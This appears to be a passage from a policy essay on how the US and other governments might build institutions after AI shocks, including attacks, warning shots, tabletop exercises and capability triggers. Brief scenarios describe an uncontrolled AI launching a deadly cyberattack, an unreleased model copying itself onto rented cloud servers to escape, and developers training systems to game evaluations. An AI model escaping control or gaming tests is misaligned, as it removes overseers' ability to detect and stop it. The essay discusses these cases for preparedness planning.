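An AI-assisted attack that killed many people would be obvious to everyone, and a president would have strong reasons to sponsor a response. Congress can act quickly after such events, as it did in creating the TSA. Agreement would take longer because investigators might need weeks to identify the attacker. The available plans are mostly lists of needs. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) collected requests for better disease surveillance and early warning from exercises about an AI-assisted biological crisis. Several agencies would claim the new work and might oppose creating a separate body. Such a body would last if attacks continued, but perhaps not if police caught one small group, as they did in Tokyo in 1995.

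Deaths caused by an AI system acting on its own would be just as visible, but harder to interpret. The company could blame a fault it had since fixed, while others could see the first sign of a much larger danger. Plans for responding range from a small emergency unit to a complete halt, so they would compete. Some senior officials favored more oversight in 2026 and might sponsor it, but others would object. Congress could provide authority and money, probably after long hearings. The companies would stand to lose, and the government depends on them for expertise and AI systems. Further failures could give a new regulator work to do, but it could look unnecessary after a few years without them.

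A secret finding has to convince only a few people, and they can agree more easily on a mathematical result because specialists can check it, as they checked the MAUD report's physics in 1941. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a mild case that July, in which Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected a system in use. The government already has replacement encryption standards. It has no settled plan for controlling the laboratories that find the flaws, but it does have sponsors for one. VandeHei writes that the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency, to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

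A president could respond to a secret finding with orders and classified funds, but passing a new statute would require telling Congress. Secrecy would keep opponents from organizing, though the companies could still refuse to cooperate. Few people would publicly defend a secret body, and its job might end once everyone had replaced the broken system.

People would notice sudden job losses first at particular companies and later in official statistics. Economists would argue over whether AI, a recession or trade was to blame. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends emergency plans that cover major effects on the labor market, but security agencies have no obvious role in such plans. Politicians would sponsor help for workers, and Congress could pay for it quickly, as it did in 2020. Few agencies would lose from larger benefits, although AI companies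 would fight a tax on automation. Voters would defend the payments, but payments alone would increase spending without reorganizing any institutions.

Steady progress can change expert opinion without changing institutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Experts still disagreed widely, and no official had to respond by a particular day. Without a deadline, sponsors and money are hard to find. Agencies or companies that might lose have time to resist, though planners also have more time to write a good plan. A body founded this way would lack the support that public fear brings, but it also would not depend on that fear.

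### The plans already on paper

In the best-known proposal, made in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Congress would give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The commission based its plan on competition with China, so a Chinese breakthrough would most strengthen the case for it.

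*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more drastic version in which the government takes direct control of all AGI development, without judging whether this would be a good idea. It suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to steer so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a leading model. This would be close to nationalization, though it is disputed whether the law allows it without approval from Congress or the courts.

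To make such a project safer, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a fast channel for warnings and a board with legal power to stop work. The model for the channel is a system the intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Supporters of a national project want to reach AGI before an adversary does. Barnett and Scher (2025), who oppose such a project, acknowledge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that one central organization could impose safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

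*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage, because rivals would fear both its success and an accident. It predicts cyberattacks on the project, or even strikes on its data centers. If the paper is right, a crash program adopted after one shock could cause another. Its argument assumes that rivals could see the project clearly and disable it, and Barnett and Scher doubt that this will stay true. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

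Emergency-preparedness plans are more modest. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) propose a federal unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. They also propose regular drills, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the inspectors at nuclear power plants. They favor these measures because governments can prepare for a threat without knowing exactly what form it will take. One of their examples of such preparation, the White House pandemic office, had no staff by mid-2025.

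China could fit a similar plan into existing law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law already covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. It examines how dangerous capabilities, measured in advance, could trigger stronger precautions.

Barnett and Scher would go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would eventually use it to halt work on the most advanced systems, possibly for decades. Building the switch is easier to defend than the halt, because people who doubt the forecast of extinction might still want the ability to stop.

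The Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026 would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who, speaking personally, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

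Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government had also been calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development. The bill has a detailed plan and some outside support, but it has no sponsor close to President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, and it faces a Republican Congress.

### Would a warning bring action?

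People who study AI risk often hope for a "warning shot", an event that reveals a serious danger without causing a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives some reasons to expect one. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might fail in an obvious way before it could cause a catastrophe. Slow progress would also leave more time for such failures.

An alarming AI event may be more likely than agreement that it was a warning. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023, the writer Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In remarks quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern said that what one person sees as a warning, another sees as a minor bug. The essay itself says that a warning works when people already know what evidence would change their minds, recognize it quickly and see what to do next. This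 is close to Kingdon's view that an event must strengthen an existing worry and coincide with an available solution.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that even a clear warning may not slow a race. Suppose two countries compete, and the winner gains 100 while the loser gains nothing. Both expect to lose 50 from a possible AI disaster, whoever wins, so winning is worth 50 and losing is worth −50. If a warning convinces both that the expected loss is 100, winning is worth 0 and losing −100, but winning is still better by 100. If each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning gives it even more reason to hurry.

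A rule that charged the winner alone an expected 120 in damages would change the choice, because the winner would end up with −120, worse than the loser's −100. The paper concludes that a warning helps only if it is severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the winnings. The model compares leading with following, so it applies less to rivals who agree to stop together. Since fear alone may leave everyone racing, the model still gives a good reason to judge a warning by the rules it produces.

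Repeated small incidents might also lead officials to treat danger as routine. RAND researchers expect that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies connect AI agents to complicated systems. History only partly supports this worry, because the failed Iran rescue and the Beirut bombing together strengthened the case for the Goldwater-Nichols Act. People inside and outside the Pentagon had kept arguing for one explanation and one plan for years. A series of AI incidents with different causes and no shared explanation would be easier to forget.

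*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for treating the attacks as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing.

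Because FlowGPT was privately owned, the players could not test it independently and had to rely on what its developer told them. Their government had also funded the company, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Then a second company released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the players' leverage over the first developer no longer helped.

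Private companies sometimes disclose dangers. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and the leading American companies told the NSA about their progress on encryption. Private ownership weakens the government's authority more than it obscures signs of danger, at least while companies choose to be candid.

### Who gets the blame

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on blame. It describes four two-hour exercises in which players advised a fictional president after a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted power and water. Nobody knew who was responsible. If China had done it, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an uncontrolled AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate quickly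 with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related set of six exercises that began with reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Players who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In the second half, an American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support, and the players had no good way to check the claim.

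That uncertainty makes threats easier to exaggerate. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI attract investment partly because nobody can test them yet. The argument is weaker for measured abilities such as hacking, but officials who relied on a company's account of a rival's progress could still repeat the mistakes of the missile gap.

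These exercises are better evidence of how people argue than of what a government would do, partly because no player had a budget or a career at stake. By October 2025 RAND's team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, according to team member Girven, but each lasted only about two hours. In the Los Angeles scenario, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same session.

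Real events support the claim about rivals better than the claim about companies. DeepSeek R1 led American officials to call for more data centers. The Hugging Face intrusion led to proposals for regulating companies, but also to the voluntary accord. When a company is blamed, regulators have an argument for new rules, but the company can answer it, hire lobbyists and warn that the rules would help China. A rival government doesn't have that kind of influence in Congress.

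### A four-day power failure

Suppose attackers use AI agents to disable control systems at several Midwestern utilities during a cold week in January. Eight million people lose power for four days, and 150 die.

Such an attack would be unusual. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected, but thinks AI may change some of the reasons for this. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security services, so they know the problem but could also profit from the warning.

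| Part | What would help | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Everyone notices the blackout | Utilities need days to prove an attack, and longer to show that AI mattered |
| Agreement | The deaths make inaction hard to defend | Officials variously blame China, criminals, careless utilities and the model's developer |
| Plan | Proposals for an emergency unit and an AI department exist | Neither was written mainly for the power grid |
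| Sponsor | Several officials can reach the president directly | They disagree about regulating AI |
| Authority and money | The energy secretary can give grid operators emergency orders, and Congress can fund repairs | The orders are temporary, and a new agency needs a statute |
| Way past the losers | Utilities accept money for backup equipment | Existing agencies compete for the work, and AI companies oppose inspections |
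| Reason to last | Inspectors or repair crews would have a continuing job | Power returns, and attention moves on before Congress votes |

Disputes over blame would probably stall the process first. In July 2026, *Red Kraken*, an exercise run by the Washington research center CSIS, put members of two House committees in charge of the American response to Chinese cyberattacks. An AI agent trained on more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. Defense One reports that the players had to decide which networks to defend first and judge whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Officials facing such decisions would have little time in the first days to design an agency.

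If investigators blamed China, the United States would probably retaliate, spend more on cyber forces and speed up its work on military AI. If they blamed criminals who had used an American company's model, Congress would have a stronger reason to regulate the company. The company might argue, perhaps correctly, that better-protected utilities would have survived. Players in the Los Angeles exercises wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, trusted backups and a way to shut down particular systems. A government could adopt all of these whoever was to blame, but it could give the work to existing agencies.

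All seven parts may be unlikely to occur together even if each is likely on its own. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being present, all seven would be present only 48 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure falls to 21 percent. The chances are not independent, because 150 deaths would make several parts more likely. The calculation still helps explain why a shocking attack could lead to repairs and a larger budget rather than a reorganization.

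### Acting on measured capabilities

A government could instead decide in advance what it will do when tests show that AI has reached a certain ability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects or automating more than half of AI research.

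*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives an example in which planners imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. Officials can answer these questions without estimating how likely an escape is, and any gap in the answers shows what to fix.

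Hastings-Woodhouse adds that developers should have to report a capability well before the point at which they must stop. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to run new tests whenever effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms, had doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold one.

The strongest reason to act early is that governments may later lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this could happen as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. It is possible that nobody will recognize the point of no return when it comes. Barnett thinks governments could preserve their options with relatively little sacrifice today, though critics of a halt would probably expect a greater one. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on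 AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a smaller step, a single congressional committee to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

Measurement is the weak point of this approach. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and that developers may train systems to do well on them. A threshold set too low would cause false alarms and accusations of exaggerating the threat, while one set too high would be useless. Independent testers and regular revision would reduce both problems, but they would need money and access before a crisis had created support for providing either.

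The United States already has part of such a system in the NSA's secret hacking test, though a high score leads only to a voluntary review. The response to the encryption findings was more encouraging, because the NSA acted before anyone was known to have used AI to break the existing systems. It could act that early because the companies had chosen to report what they found.
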